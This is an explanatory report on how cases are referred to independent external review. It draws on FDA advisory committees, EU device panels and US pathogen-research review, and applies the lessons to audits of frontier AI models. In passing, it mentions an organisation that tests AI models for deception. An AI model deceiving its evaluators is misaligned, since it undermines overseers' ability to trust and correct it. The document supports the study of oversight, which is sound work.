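# When AI deployments should be referred to independent external review

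## What external review is and how a case reaches it

External review is an assessment of a planned or existing decision by people who work for neither the body that decides nor the party that benefits. For example, a drug regulator asks independent physicians whether a new medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. An environment agency asks university scientists whether the evidence supports its proposed limit on air pollution. A company that has built an artificial intelligence (AI) model lets an outside laboratory test it before release. The regulator, agency or company usually still makes the final decision.

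Few organisations send every decision to outsiders, so someone has to choose which ones to send. A referral is the act of sending a case to external review, and a trigger is the condition that requires or allows someone to refer it. A trigger can be a numerical threshold in a statute, a list of circumstances in an agency's guidance, or an official's sense that a case is difficult.

### Internal review, regulators' assessments and audits

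Internal review relies on an organisation's own staff. A company's safety team knows the product well and can see confidential material, but the company pays the team and gains from a favourable answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but still lack the access they need to judge risk.

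A regulator's own assessment is also different from external review. Staff scientists at a drug regulator are independent of the drug company, but their assessment is not external because they work for the body that makes the decision. Whether a review is external therefore depends on who decides. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, carries out an external review when it examines a model whose developer will decide on the release. If the government could block the release based on those tests, they would be closer to a regulator's own assessment.

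*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. A routine audit happens on a schedule, without a referral, and may never examine whether a particular decision was sound. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored AI companies' safety policies, found that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed to roughly annual third-party reviews but confined them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such an audit and still make a bad decision about a model. The distinction between audit and referral is not sharp, because *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes audits triggered by major training runs, model releases and serious incidents.

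### The five steps of a referral

A case begins when a company files an application, an agency drafts a rule, or a developer finishes a model. The party that wants the decision usually chooses when to submit the case and what the submission covers. Some cases begin on a fixed schedule instead. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to revisit national air-quality standards every five years.

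Legislators or agency heads usually write the trigger, but an official or a company has to decide whether a case meets it. When the developer or user of an AI system makes that decision about its own system, this is called self-classification. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that lawmakers define which uses need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed or designated outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. They would bar IVOs from deciding which risks warrant regulation, so that reviewers cannot press their own priorities.

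At the third step, a panel or assessor receives a question and evidence, and whoever writes the question has considerable influence over the answer. Daval and Kesselheim (2023), in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*, compared the outside panels of several US health and environmental agencies. They recommend that at least one question be "confirmable", meaning that the agency must afterwards either follow the answer or visibly reject it. "Should the drug be approved?" is confirmable, while a question about what might improve patients' access to a device is not, though the discussion may be useful. The party with the most at stake usually holds the evidence. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues point out that the evidence is split between the developer, which knows how it built the model, and the organisation using the model, which knows how it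 performs at work if it has kept records.

The reviewers make the choice at the fourth step, when they give advice or a verdict. The decision-maker can reject advice but must follow a verdict. The EPA's air-quality panel gives its advice in long reports, in which members can dissent. The panel that advises Medicare, the US public health insurer, votes on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2018 Medicare officials asked its members how confident they were that hospitals must have done a minimum number of conventional valve operations before starting to offer a newer heart-valve procedure, and the average answer was 3.78. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues want findings to count as "evidence, not verdicts", with regulators, courts and insurers deciding the consequences. They would also let a reviewer report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by withholding evidence.

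Finally, the decider acts. If the advice is not binding, the main constraint on the decider is a duty to explain. The EPA must say where and why a proposed air standard departs from its panel's recommendations. When Daval and Kesselheim wrote, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a more elaborate written procedure, though it was not binding. A director who disagreed with the vaccine panel was to send it a memo, let it revise or defend its view, and then publish a notice for 30 days of public comment. Daval and Kesselheim could find no such notice for the director's 2021 decision to overrule the panel on COVID-19 boosters.

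### Mandatory, discretionary and refer-or-explain triggers

Suppose that a public agency builds dams and that a panel of outside engineers is available to check its designs.

Under a mandatory trigger, every dam taller than 15 metres goes to the panel before construction starts. Everyone can tell in advance which dams will be reviewed, and nobody can quietly skip the review. However, the agency will refer a 16-metre dam on solid rock but not a 14-metre dam on a fault line above a town.

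Under a discretionary trigger, the chief engineer may send any dam to the panel, including one on a fault line. But she can also go years without referring any because she is busy, is confident that the dams are safe, or does not want to hear the panel's answer.

Under a refer-or-explain rule, every dam taller than 15 metres goes to the panel unless the chief engineer publishes her reasons for skipping the review. She can still decide to skip it, but if she does nothing, the review goes ahead. The rule's strength depends on what reasons she has to give and whether somebody is ready to read them and object. Congress wrote a rule of this type for new drugs in 2007.

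In practice, the line between mandatory and discretionary referral is not always clear. Congress requires the EPA to consult its air-quality panel on each revision. Medicare officials have discretion over what they refer to their panel, but they issued guidance in 2006 listing signs that a case is suitable, including significant controversy among experts and studies with conflicting results. Outsiders can compare the officials' choices with that list. As of 2023, the CDC's panel voted on all newly approved vaccines although no statute required it, a practice that can have the same effect as a mandate for as long as officials continue it.

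### Why most cases never go to outsiders

In 1976, Congress required outside advice on most regulatory decisions about medical devices, but it repealed the requirement in 1990. Daval and Kesselheim write that it "may never have been practical", given how many devices the regulator reviews.

The shortage of reviewers is more severe in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full time to assess the safety of the most advanced models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception by models, had 15 to 20. Assessors therefore ration their effort, based partly on how dangerous a system might be and partly on how much they would learn from studying it. Later in 2026, Kalkar and three colleagues also described the pool as small and said it overlapped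 heavily with the companies' own staff. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which has a stake in the field's growth, but their account agrees with the earlier estimate.

Review also takes time. Leading AI laboratories release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a two-month review that began at release would end around when the next model came out. Developers have responded by demanding very short turnarounds, which make it harder for evaluators to reach confident conclusions. Even drug advisory committees, whose meetings often run past five hours, typically get no more than an hour and a half for questions, deliberation and voting. Applicants also bear the delay and expense, and a small company that cannot afford an audit may drop the product.

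Some reviews change nothing because the panel agrees with what the decision-maker already planned to do. Daval and Kesselheim find four purposes in the literature on outside panels: gathering information, making the process visible, lending credibility and holding the agency to account. A review that leaves the decision unchanged may still serve the last three, but it takes up hours that the same experts could have spent on a case where the answer was in doubt.

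### The two referral errors

Anyone who applies a trigger can refer a case that does not need review or miss one that does. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls these errors false positives and false negatives, and notes that people differ in which they would rather tolerate.

Emergency medicine has a similar sorting problem, with well-measured error rates. An ambulance crew has to decide whether an injured patient needs the full trauma team, and calling the team takes resources away from other patients. This is not external review, because the team works for the hospital. Overtriage means calling the team for a minor injury, and undertriage means failing to call it for a severe one. According to *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system*, undertriage can worsen the patient's outcome, while overtriage mainly burdens the hospital. The American College of Surgeons therefore recommends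 a stricter limit on undertriage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives the limits as at most 5 percent undertriage and up to perhaps 35 percent overtriage, and adds that no inclusive trauma system in the world stays within the undertriage limit without excessive overtriage.

Loosening the trigger for referral reduces missed cases but increases needless reviews, and tightening it does the reverse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases need review. A loose trigger might refer 200 cases and catch 48 of the 50, with 152 needless reviews and 2 missed cases. A strict trigger might refer 60 and catch 35, with 25 needless reviews and 15 missed cases. To reduce both errors, the person sorting the cases needs better information or more skill. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* notes that triage becomes more precise when physicians take part. The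 same study describes some mistakes as unavoidable because crews decide early and symptoms develop later.

Hospitals can count their mistakes because they soon learn how badly the patient was hurt, but regulators mostly lack this feedback. An official who skips an external review may never find out what the reviewers would have noticed, whereas everyone can see the expense and delay of a needless one. Complaints will therefore tend to make the trigger for review stricter, so that fewer cases are referred, whether or not that is wise.

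### What the AI terms mean

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text, images or predictions. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window or a content filter. Bengio and colleagues draw this distinction, which affects review because a model can behave differently once it is connected to other software.

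Deployment means releasing a model or system to the public or using it for a specific task in an organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines deployment to include use inside the developer's own company, so a model can be deployed without being released to the public. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system or substantially adapts it. European Union law calls a body that develops an AI system a "provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work, such as a bank, a hospital or a city council, and it can also be the developer.

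A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes models whose performance on a broad set of standard tests is at most one year behind the best. An unchanged model can therefore leave the category when its competitors improve.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several current AI laws use it as a threshold because a number is easy to administer and companies can predict whether they will exceed it. It is a proxy for capability, but it has become less accurate because developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good outputs, and from extra computation while the model is running. A threshold that counts only the first stage of training excludes both.

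### One model, two uses

An employer can use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues use this example to argue that the need for outside review depends on the context of deployment. They would first ask whether a particular use of the tool needs evaluation at all, and then whether an outside body has to do it, since the developer's own tests or existing sector rules may be enough.

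Someone who asks a model to draft an email reads it before sending it and can correct a clumsy sentence. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, has little to appeal against, and cannot get the job once someone else has it. If the model marks down a certain kind of applicant, it can do so thousands of times before anyone compares the results. Accordingly, the EU's AI Act includes employment among its high-risk categories, which the *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) sets out.

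However, some risks come from the model rather than the context in which it is used. A model that can help someone build a weapon has that ability in every product that contains it, and an employer who bought an email assistant cannot test for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly focuses on developers because they control the systems' basic capabilities and behaviour. This focus is compatible with attention to context if one trigger for review depends on the model and another on its use.

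They leave open what counts as a case. Unlike a drug, which is the same molecule in every pharmacy, an AI system changes when its developer updates the model or its deployer puts it to a new use. Kalkar and colleagues would not let a finding carry over automatically to the updated model or the new use. Whoever writes a trigger for AI therefore has to specify which changes are large enough to restart the process.

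## How the US drug regulator decides what to refer

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices in the United States. It can refer questions to advisory committees, which are standing panels of outside experts whose advice is not binding. The FDA had 32 of these committees in June 2024. Its referral system is one of the best documented because the committees generally meet in public and researchers have counted the meetings for decades.

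Most FDA decisions never reach an advisory committee. In *Remarks by Dr. Califf and Dr. Bumpus at the FDA Public Meeting*, Califf (2024), then the FDA commissioner, said the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and described committees as a resource for the unusually complex ones. According to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*, the choice is usually made by the review division, the FDA staff assessing the product. These staff therefore often decide whether outsiders will examine their own work.

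### The rules, from devices to new drugs

The FDA began consulting outsiders in the 1960s on its own initiative. A 1962 law had required it to check that drugs were effective as well as safe, and it did not have enough expertise in-house. Daval and Kesselheim recount that between 1966 and 1970, outside panels reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations from the years when companies had needed to show only safety. Nobody had to choose which drugs to refer, because the panels were reviewing a fixed backlog.

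In 1976, Congress required the FDA to consult a panel when it approved, banned or classified a medical device. This was the first law to make the agency refer particular kinds of decision. Congress repealed the requirement in 1990, and referral of device decisions is still mandatory only in rare cases, such as some classifications of devices that predate the 1976 law. An application to sell a new device in the highest risk class does not have to go to a panel.

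For prescription drugs, the FDA wrote its own trigger in 1979. The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Utilization of an advisory committee on the initiative of FDA*. It lets the commissioner send any matter involving a prescription drug to a committee, and it gives high priority to an unapproved drug if the drug

- may be a therapeutic advance over what is already on sale,
- poses significant safety hazards,
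- has benefits and risks so close that approval is a fine judgement,
- uses a new formulation or a new way of delivering the drug,
- is the subject of major scientific or public controversy, or
- may need special conditions, such as a boxed warning or limits on distribution.

A drug already on the market gets high priority if, for example, researchers discover a new hazard or the FDA might withdraw it. A committee can also ask to review a drug in its own field. The commissioner is supposed to agree whenever feasible, but may refuse if the committee has more pressing work.

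The next major change came after the painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. It had caused an estimated 38,000 deaths. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that committees review every drug whose active ingredient the FDA had not approved before (a "new molecular entity"), either before approval or soon after.

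Congress chose something weaker that year, a refer-or-explain rule. Under the U.S. Code (2020), before the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either refer the drug to a committee or summarise its reasons for not doing so in the action letter, which tells the company the decision.

In draft guidance a year later, the FDA (2008) proposed criteria for when its staff should refer a case. Staff should generally refer a matter if it was of great public interest, if it was highly controversial, or if the agency needed a special type of expertise, and otherwise they should generally not. The draft listed typical situations for referral, including a first-in-class product, doubts about a trial's design, and a serious scientific disagreement among the FDA's own staff. The FDA also said it planned to extend the refer-or-explain rule to every first-of-a-kind medical product, including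 devices.

The FDA does not seem to have finalised this guidance. A 2012 list in the FDA's *Regulatory Information* pages still showed it as a draft, and the more recent *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents* list leaves it out.

In a few narrow cases, referral is also mandatory. The FDA must consult a committee before it issues regulations on compounding, in which pharmacies mix drugs themselves. Since 2023, a company can demand a committee meeting when the FDA uses a fast procedure to withdraw a drug's accelerated approval. The agency grants this type of approval on early evidence while the company runs further trials.

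### Why the list and the reasons bind so little

The 1979 list ranks cases but does not require anyone to refer them, so the commissioner could lawfully skip the committee even for a drug that matched four of the categories. The commissioner sets each committee's agenda by comparing the matters pending in its class of drugs, so the same drug might get a meeting in a quiet year but not in a busy one.

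Officials could still use the list to explain their choices, but they generally do not mention it when they decline to convene a committee, according to Daval and Kesselheim. If the FDA had to state which categories a drug met and why it still did not convene a committee, critics could check its explanation.

The reasons the FDA gives under the 2007 law for not referring a drug are short. In its 2013 approval letter for the cancer drug Imbruvica, the FDA explained in one sentence that the application raised no "significant safety or efficacy issues in the intended population". It gave nearly the same reason in a 2022 letter for Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug, adding only that any issues were not unexpected for a drug of its class. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How and when the FDA seeks outside advice on drug approvals* (2022) notes that Sotyktu had two successful late-stage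 trials, so the reason may well have been sound. But the FDA's own reviewers decided that there were no significant issues, and an outside panel might have tested that conclusion.

In another letter, from 2023, the agency told the maker of Fabhalta that it had skipped committee review partly because the drug was not the first of its type for the same disease. This reason is more useful because an outsider can check it against a list of approved drugs.

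The rule is also weak because the regulator gives its reason in the letter that announces the approval, too late for anyone to use it to argue for a meeting. The letter goes to the company, which has just won approval and is unlikely to complain that the review was too easy. The provision does not name anyone to check whether the reason is adequate.

When Daval and Kesselheim wrote in 2023, the FDA did not publish its letters rejecting drugs. It now does, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025), an article in the consumer group Public Citizen's newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills News. However, the wording of the 2007 law refers to drugs that the FDA approves, so a rejection letter may not include a reason for skipping a committee.

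### How often the FDA refers

Researchers usually measure referral as the share of newly approved drugs that a committee reviewed before approval.

| Approval period | Drugs a committee reviewed first | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2006 | 251 of 571 | 44% | Daval and Kesselheim |
| 2000–June 2006 | 35 of 147 | 24% | Daval and Kesselheim |
| 2011 | 17 of 29 | 59% | Association of Health Care Journalists |
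| 2017 | 4 of 46 | 9% | Association of Health Care Journalists |
| 2019 | 6 of 48 | 13% | Association of Health Care Journalists |
| 2021 | 3 | 6% | Daval and Kesselheim |

The first two rows come from older studies that Daval and Kesselheim cite, and the later rows come from their own research with another colleague. The studies did not all define a new drug the same way, so small differences between their shares mean little. The shares also leave out any drug that the FDA referred and then rejected, so they do not show how often the agency refers applications in general.

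Even so, the swings are too large to be explained by differences in counting. The rate was 52 percent in 1999, fell to about a quarter in the early 2000s, more than doubled by 2011 and then fell sharply. From 2010 to 2021, committees reviewed 114 of 482 new drugs (24 percent) before approval, as Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* ("adcomm" is short for advisory committee).

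The number of meetings shows a similar decline. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the minutes of 409 meetings of the human drug committees held between 2010 and 2021. The annual total fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings on whether to approve a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. Meetings without a vote on any regulatory action, at which members discussed matters such as how companies should design their trials, fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021.

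The figure for 2021 is, if anything, too high, because the researchers counted a single event, at which members voted on six uses of three cancer drugs, as six meetings. If they had counted it once, the year's total would have been 13.

More recent figures cover all FDA committees, including those for vaccines and devices, so they do not continue the same series. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports 29 meetings in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. It also cites an analysis by Genevieve Kanter, a professor of public policy, which found that meetings about drugs fell by 72 percent in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, evidently using a narrower definition, reports seven meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024.

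In 2026 the FDA began holding more advisory committee meetings again, though the evidence is patchy. In the spring, BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* described the first meetings after the gap. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that the gene therapy committee met in July to vote on treatments for melanoma and for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. At the end of September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of how it regulates.

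### Why referrals fell

The COVID-19 pandemic is the weakest of the common explanations for the decline in referrals. The referral rate had already dropped to 9 percent in 2017. It fell again from 13 percent in 2019 to 8 percent in 2020, a figure Public Citizen highlights, and the disruption may have contributed. But the committees moved online, and Daval and Kesselheim point out that virtual meetings are in important ways easier to arrange than in-person ones.

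Review deadlines give staff a reason to avoid meetings. The FDA works towards target dates for its decisions on new drugs, and any committee meeting has to take place before then. Staff must announce the meeting at least two weeks ahead, prepare briefing papers and write the questions. The median time from a favourable vote to approval was 74 days. However, the FDA has worked to such dates since the 1990s, and most new drugs still went to a committee in 2011, so deadlines alone cannot explain why staff skipped so many more meetings afterwards.

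Limited staff time is a more plausible explanation, because the workload grew. On the counts above, the agency approved 29 new drugs in 2011 and 46 in 2017. If it had only had enough staff for 17 referrals a year, the referral rate would have fallen from 59 percent to 37 percent. It actually fell to 9 percent, because the number of referrals dropped from 17 to 4. A fixed limit on staff time would therefore account for less than half of the decline.

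The staff shortage is much easier to see in 2025. That April, the FDA's parent department dismissed most of the people who knew how to organise committee meetings, according to Lawrence. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). But its leaders chose which staff to lose, and it had begun to retreat from committee meetings before the dismissals, when it cancelled one on flu vaccines in February 2025.

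The referral rate may have fallen because applications became more routine. The 2007 law covers every new active ingredient, including the third or fourth drug to work in a familiar way, and an outside panel may have little to add about those. Daval and colleagues accept that the FDA may have become more selective. This explanation is the hardest to test because the yearly rates combine all new drugs. A better study would sort each year's approvals by the 1979 categories and check whether the FDA still referred the controversial and finely balanced ones. If it did, the fall in the overall rate would matter much less.

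Stricter rules on conflicts of interest could also make it harder to fill a panel, an industry consultant suggested to BioSpace, noting that the FDA had limited the participation of company employees in April 2025. Evidence from the committees that discuss opioids gives this little support. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined 17 of their meetings held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each, and conflicts of interest led to 15 exclusions in total, roughly 3 percent of the invitations.

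One possible explanation for the decline is that officials did not want the scrutiny. A 2026 review of research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, takes the decline as a sign that the FDA is "strategic" about when it seeks outside advice. But the review relies on the study by Daval and colleagues, which measured how often committees met and could not observe why, so the motive for the years up to 2021 is still unknown.

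In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs, KFF Health News reported in *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He called the meetings redundant and a lot of work for companies and the FDA, and wanted to spend the time on bigger questions. Califf, by then out of office, replied that FDA staff find it extremely useful to hear from other experts before they decide, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*.

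The argument about the burden on companies is not very convincing, because several companies publicly asked for meetings. One of them, Sydnexis, was developing a treatment for short-sightedness in children. The FDA told it in July 2025 to prepare for a September meeting, then dropped the plan in August. The company said it had already spent millions of dollars preparing. The FDA rejected the drug in October.

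The drug centre had five directors in 2025. Officials told Lawrence that the first two supported committee meetings, while Tidmarsh opposed them. His successor, Richard Pazdur, was in favour but stayed less than a month, and the next director was sceptical. The 1979 list and the 2007 law did not change during this time. Whether a drug faced an outside panel depended heavily on who was director when its application came up, which is predictable when officials have discretion over what to refer.

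### What refer-or-explain achieved

The 2007 law may have raised referrals for a time. Committees reviewed 24 percent of new drugs in the years before it and 59 percent in 2011. But Vioxx had also made the FDA's leaders more cautious about safety and more exposed to criticism, so they might have referred more drugs even without the law. Even in the peak year, 13 of 30 novel drugs did not go to a committee, according to *FDA Approving More Novel Drugs Without Advisory Committee Review*, a report in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

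The law did create a record of the FDA's reasons. The agency does not routinely explain elsewhere why it has not convened a committee, so the sentence in the approval letter is often the only official reason a journalist or researcher can find. Daval and two colleagues used such material to conclude in 2022 that the agency gave only a "broad rationale" for not referring drugs.

The law did not keep referrals from falling. The same text was in force in 2011 and 2021, but the referral rate in 2021 was about a tenth of the 2011 rate. Referral is formally the default, but it means holding a meeting that takes weeks of work, while a reviewer can avoid it by adding one stock sentence to a letter the agency has to write anyway. Under those conditions, not referring became the normal practice.

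In 2016, Congress passed a stricter rule for opioids, which is reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code. To skip the advisory committee, officials must find that a referral would not serve public health and that the scientific evidence does not make one necessary. They must also send their reasons to the two congressional committees that oversee health. Unlike a company that has just won approval, those committees have some reason to object and can call officials to a hearing.

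Daval and his colleagues have proposed that the FDA publish specific criteria for referral, so that the public can compare each decision with a standard set in advance. They also want it to commit to consulting a committee on certain types of decision, such as accelerated approvals, as Schneider (2022) reported in *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*. If the FDA refused, Congress could set these minimum requirements by law, and officials could still refer other cases. One of the proposers, Kesselheim, is not a neutral observer, because he had resigned from an FDA committee in protest at the approval of an Alzheimer's drug that it had voted against. But under his group's proposal, a committee would have reviewed at least one of the drugs above, Imbruvica, because the FDA gave it accelerated approval.

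## Referral systems with a separate screening stage

At the FDA, the staff who assess a drug usually also decide whether outsiders will look at it. Some other systems have a separate screening stage, in which a screener takes a quick first look and decides which cases get the full review. Screening takes much less work, so the screener can look at every eligible case and save the review panel's time for the few that need it.

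As with any referral decision, a missed case is harder to notice than a needless review, so it matters who screens cases and what they gain or lose by referring them.

In the European Union (EU), outside experts screen high-risk medical devices. In the United States, research funders screen experiments on dangerous pathogens. In the UK, regulators' own officials screen mergers and financial firms. For gene-transfer trials in the United States, the outside panel did its own screening until 2016, when local committees took over.

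### High-risk medical devices in the European Union

A company that wants to sell a high-risk medical device in the EU needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check devices. Manufacturers choose and pay these bodies. Before certifying some devices, the notified body must consult an outside expert panel coordinated by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). These devices are implants in the highest risk class, such as pacemakers and breast implants, and certain devices that put medicines into the body or remove them, such as infusion pumps. The panel reviews the notified body's assessment of the manufacturer's clinical evidence rather than assessing the device from scratch.

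EMA's *High-risk medical devices* sets out the procedure. The notified body begins by checking whether the device is exempt. It does not have to consult a panel if

- it is renewing a certificate issued under the current EU regulation,
- the device is a modified version of one already on sale, and the change does not affect the balance of benefits and risks, or
- the EU has common specifications for the clinical evaluation of that type of device.

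If no exemption applies, screening experts have 21 days to decide whether the device needs a full opinion. They consider how novel the device is and whether the procedure it belongs to could have a major clinical or health impact. They also look for a significant increase in serious incidents and for scientifically valid health concerns about that type of device, for example about its materials or what happens when it fails. If they decide against an opinion, the notified body continues as usual. Otherwise, a panel of specialists has another 39 days to write the opinion.

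The screeners can draw on researchers' published concerns and hospitals' incident reports only if patients already use that type of device. For a completely new device, the screeners have to rely mostly on novelty.

EMA's *Medical devices*, part of its report on 2025, gives these annual totals:

| Year | Applications screened | Full opinions completed | Opinions as a share of screenings |
|---|---|---|---|
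| 2022 | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| 2023 | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| 2024 | 73 | 6 | 8% |
| 2025 | 118 | 14 | 12% |
| Total | 268 | 28 | 10% |

The shares are approximate because a panel can complete an opinion in the year after the screening. EMA also gives a slightly different count for 2025, with 115 applications screened and 11 that needed an opinion.

The referral rate varied a lot even though the criteria stayed the same. In 2023, according to EMA, the screeners wanted an opinion on only one of the 48 applications. If every application had a 10 percent chance of referral, a year with one referral or none would occur about 4 percent of the time. The devices may have been more routine that year, or the screeners may have been stricter. The rate also depends on the period chosen. The European Commission counted 35 applications and four opinions between July 2022 and June 2023, a rate of 11 percent, according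 to Donawa's *Four opinions issued by expert panels July22-June23*.

The panel's opinion is not binding, but the notified body should give it "due consideration". Citeline's *Ten Expert Panel Opinions Published* reported that the tenth opinion, like most of the earlier ones, recommended more clinical data and a review of the product's risks. The panels therefore often considered the evidence incomplete. EMA's totals do not include how many notified bodies then delayed, narrowed or refused a certificate.

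The screening experts have little reason to avoid referrals. They work for neither the manufacturer nor the notified body, and a referral makes work for other experts but does not threaten the screeners' own projects. A low referral rate here probably means that most of the devices resembled ones doctors already understood.

The notified body has a stronger motive to avoid the panel, because a consultation delays its paying customer. It also decides whether a modification changes the balance of benefits and risks, which can be difficult to judge. EMA's figures cover only the applications that notified bodies submit, so a device that a notified body wrongly exempted would be missing from them.

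Exemptions can affect the number of reviews more than screening does. The EU has no screening stage for the highest-risk laboratory tests, known as class D in vitro diagnostics. A panel reviews the manufacturer's evidence on every such test within 60 days, unless common specifications exist or a notified body has already certified that type of test under the current rules. The panels completed only seven of these reviews from 2022 to 2025, and none in 2025. EMA does not report how many tests were exempt, but a mandatory trigger can still lead to very few reviews.

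### Gene-transfer trials in the United States

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in the 1970s to advise on experiments that combine genetic material from different organisms. The committee later began reviewing gene-transfer trials, in which doctors put genetic material into patients. Before 2016, researchers whose institutions received NIH funding for such work had to submit every trial plan. Committee members screened the plans and chose the novel ones for public discussion.

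By then, several other bodies were reviewing the same trials. The FDA had to allow each trial to begin, and the hospital or university running it had an ethics committee and a biosafety committee. NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the NIH committee still needed to review individual trials.

In 2013 the Institute of Medicine recommended keeping the committee's review only for exceptional cases. The other bodies would have to be unable to assess the trial adequately, and the trial would also have to meet at least one of these conditions:

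- It used a delivery method, genetic material or vector (the virus or other carrier that takes a gene into cells) that nobody had tried in humans.
- Its safety data came from a new laboratory or animal model whose value researchers had not confirmed.
- It carried possible toxic effects that were not widely known, which would make it hard for other reviewers to assess.

The NIH director could also refer a trial that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

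Unlike the EU's criteria, these take other reviewers into account. A risky trial might not qualify if the FDA and the local committees could judge the risk. This avoids duplicate review. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar criterion for AI, the extent to which existing oversight can already assess the system independently.

NIH adopted the main recommendations in 2016, which also changed who screened trials for review. Panel members had previously chosen the cases. Now a local ethics or biosafety committee had to request the review, and NIH had to agree that the trial met the criteria and would benefit significantly. Local committees had reasons to hold back that the panel members did not, because making a request meant admitting that they needed help and accepting a delay to a trial at their own institution.

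NIH tightened the criteria and changed the screener at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which change caused a fall in referrals after 2016. Local committees may have been right that they could assess nearly everything themselves, or they may have been reluctant to ask for outside review.

The exceptional-cases system lasted only three years. In 2018 NIH proposed to stop reviewing individual trials, saying that this duplicated the FDA's work, and it ended the reviews in 2019. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies in general. A panel that receives very few cases is easy to abolish, even if the number fell because nobody wanted to refer them.

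### Research on enhanced pandemic pathogens

In 2012, two research teams reported altering a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human respiratory disease. Such work could help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in nature, but an altered virus could also escape from a laboratory. In 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza and certain coronaviruses more transmissible or harmful. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, introduced a special review for the riskiest projects.

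GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains that an agency considering funding a project must refer it for this review if the research is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if it results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses collected from nature do not count, however dangerous they are, and the policy also excludes surveillance and vaccine development.

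The funding agency therefore does the screening. By then, scientific reviewers have judged the project sound and the agency is considering funding it.

If the agency refers the project, a departmental group assesses it against eight criteria. Among other things, the pathogen must be a credible source of a future human pandemic, the benefits must justify the risks, and there must be no safer method that is equally effective. The laboratory must also be able to work safely and respond to accidents. The group then makes a recommendation, which does not bind the agency.

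This review is external only in a limited sense. The group's chair told GAO that its members are HHS officials, so they work outside the funding agency but in the same department. HHS does not publish their names or qualifications. Officials said staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in this research. GAO accepted that concern but recommended that HHS at least publish the members' areas of expertise.

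#### Four projects

The group has reviewed only four projects, which HHS lists with their outcomes. In 2018, NIH referred two bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 but were then delayed by the funding pause. The group found both acceptable with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and these changes became conditions of the grants. Funding became available in 2019, about six years after scientific review.

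The other two referrals came in 2019 and 2024. According to HHS, the group in both cases found the work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed. NIH removed this work from the 2019 project and funded the rest. It did not fund the 2024 project.

GAO's 2023 report describes the 2019 case differently. In its account, the review group found the project acceptable with additional safety measures, and NIH then funded a version that used other methods. Under either account, NIH funded no enhancement work in that project, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the review group, and if GAO is right, NIH was more cautious than the reviewers.

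#### Were four referrals too few?

When the total was still three, US Right to Know, a campaign group critical of this research, argued in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that NIH was not referring enough projects. GAO concluded only that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every project it should.

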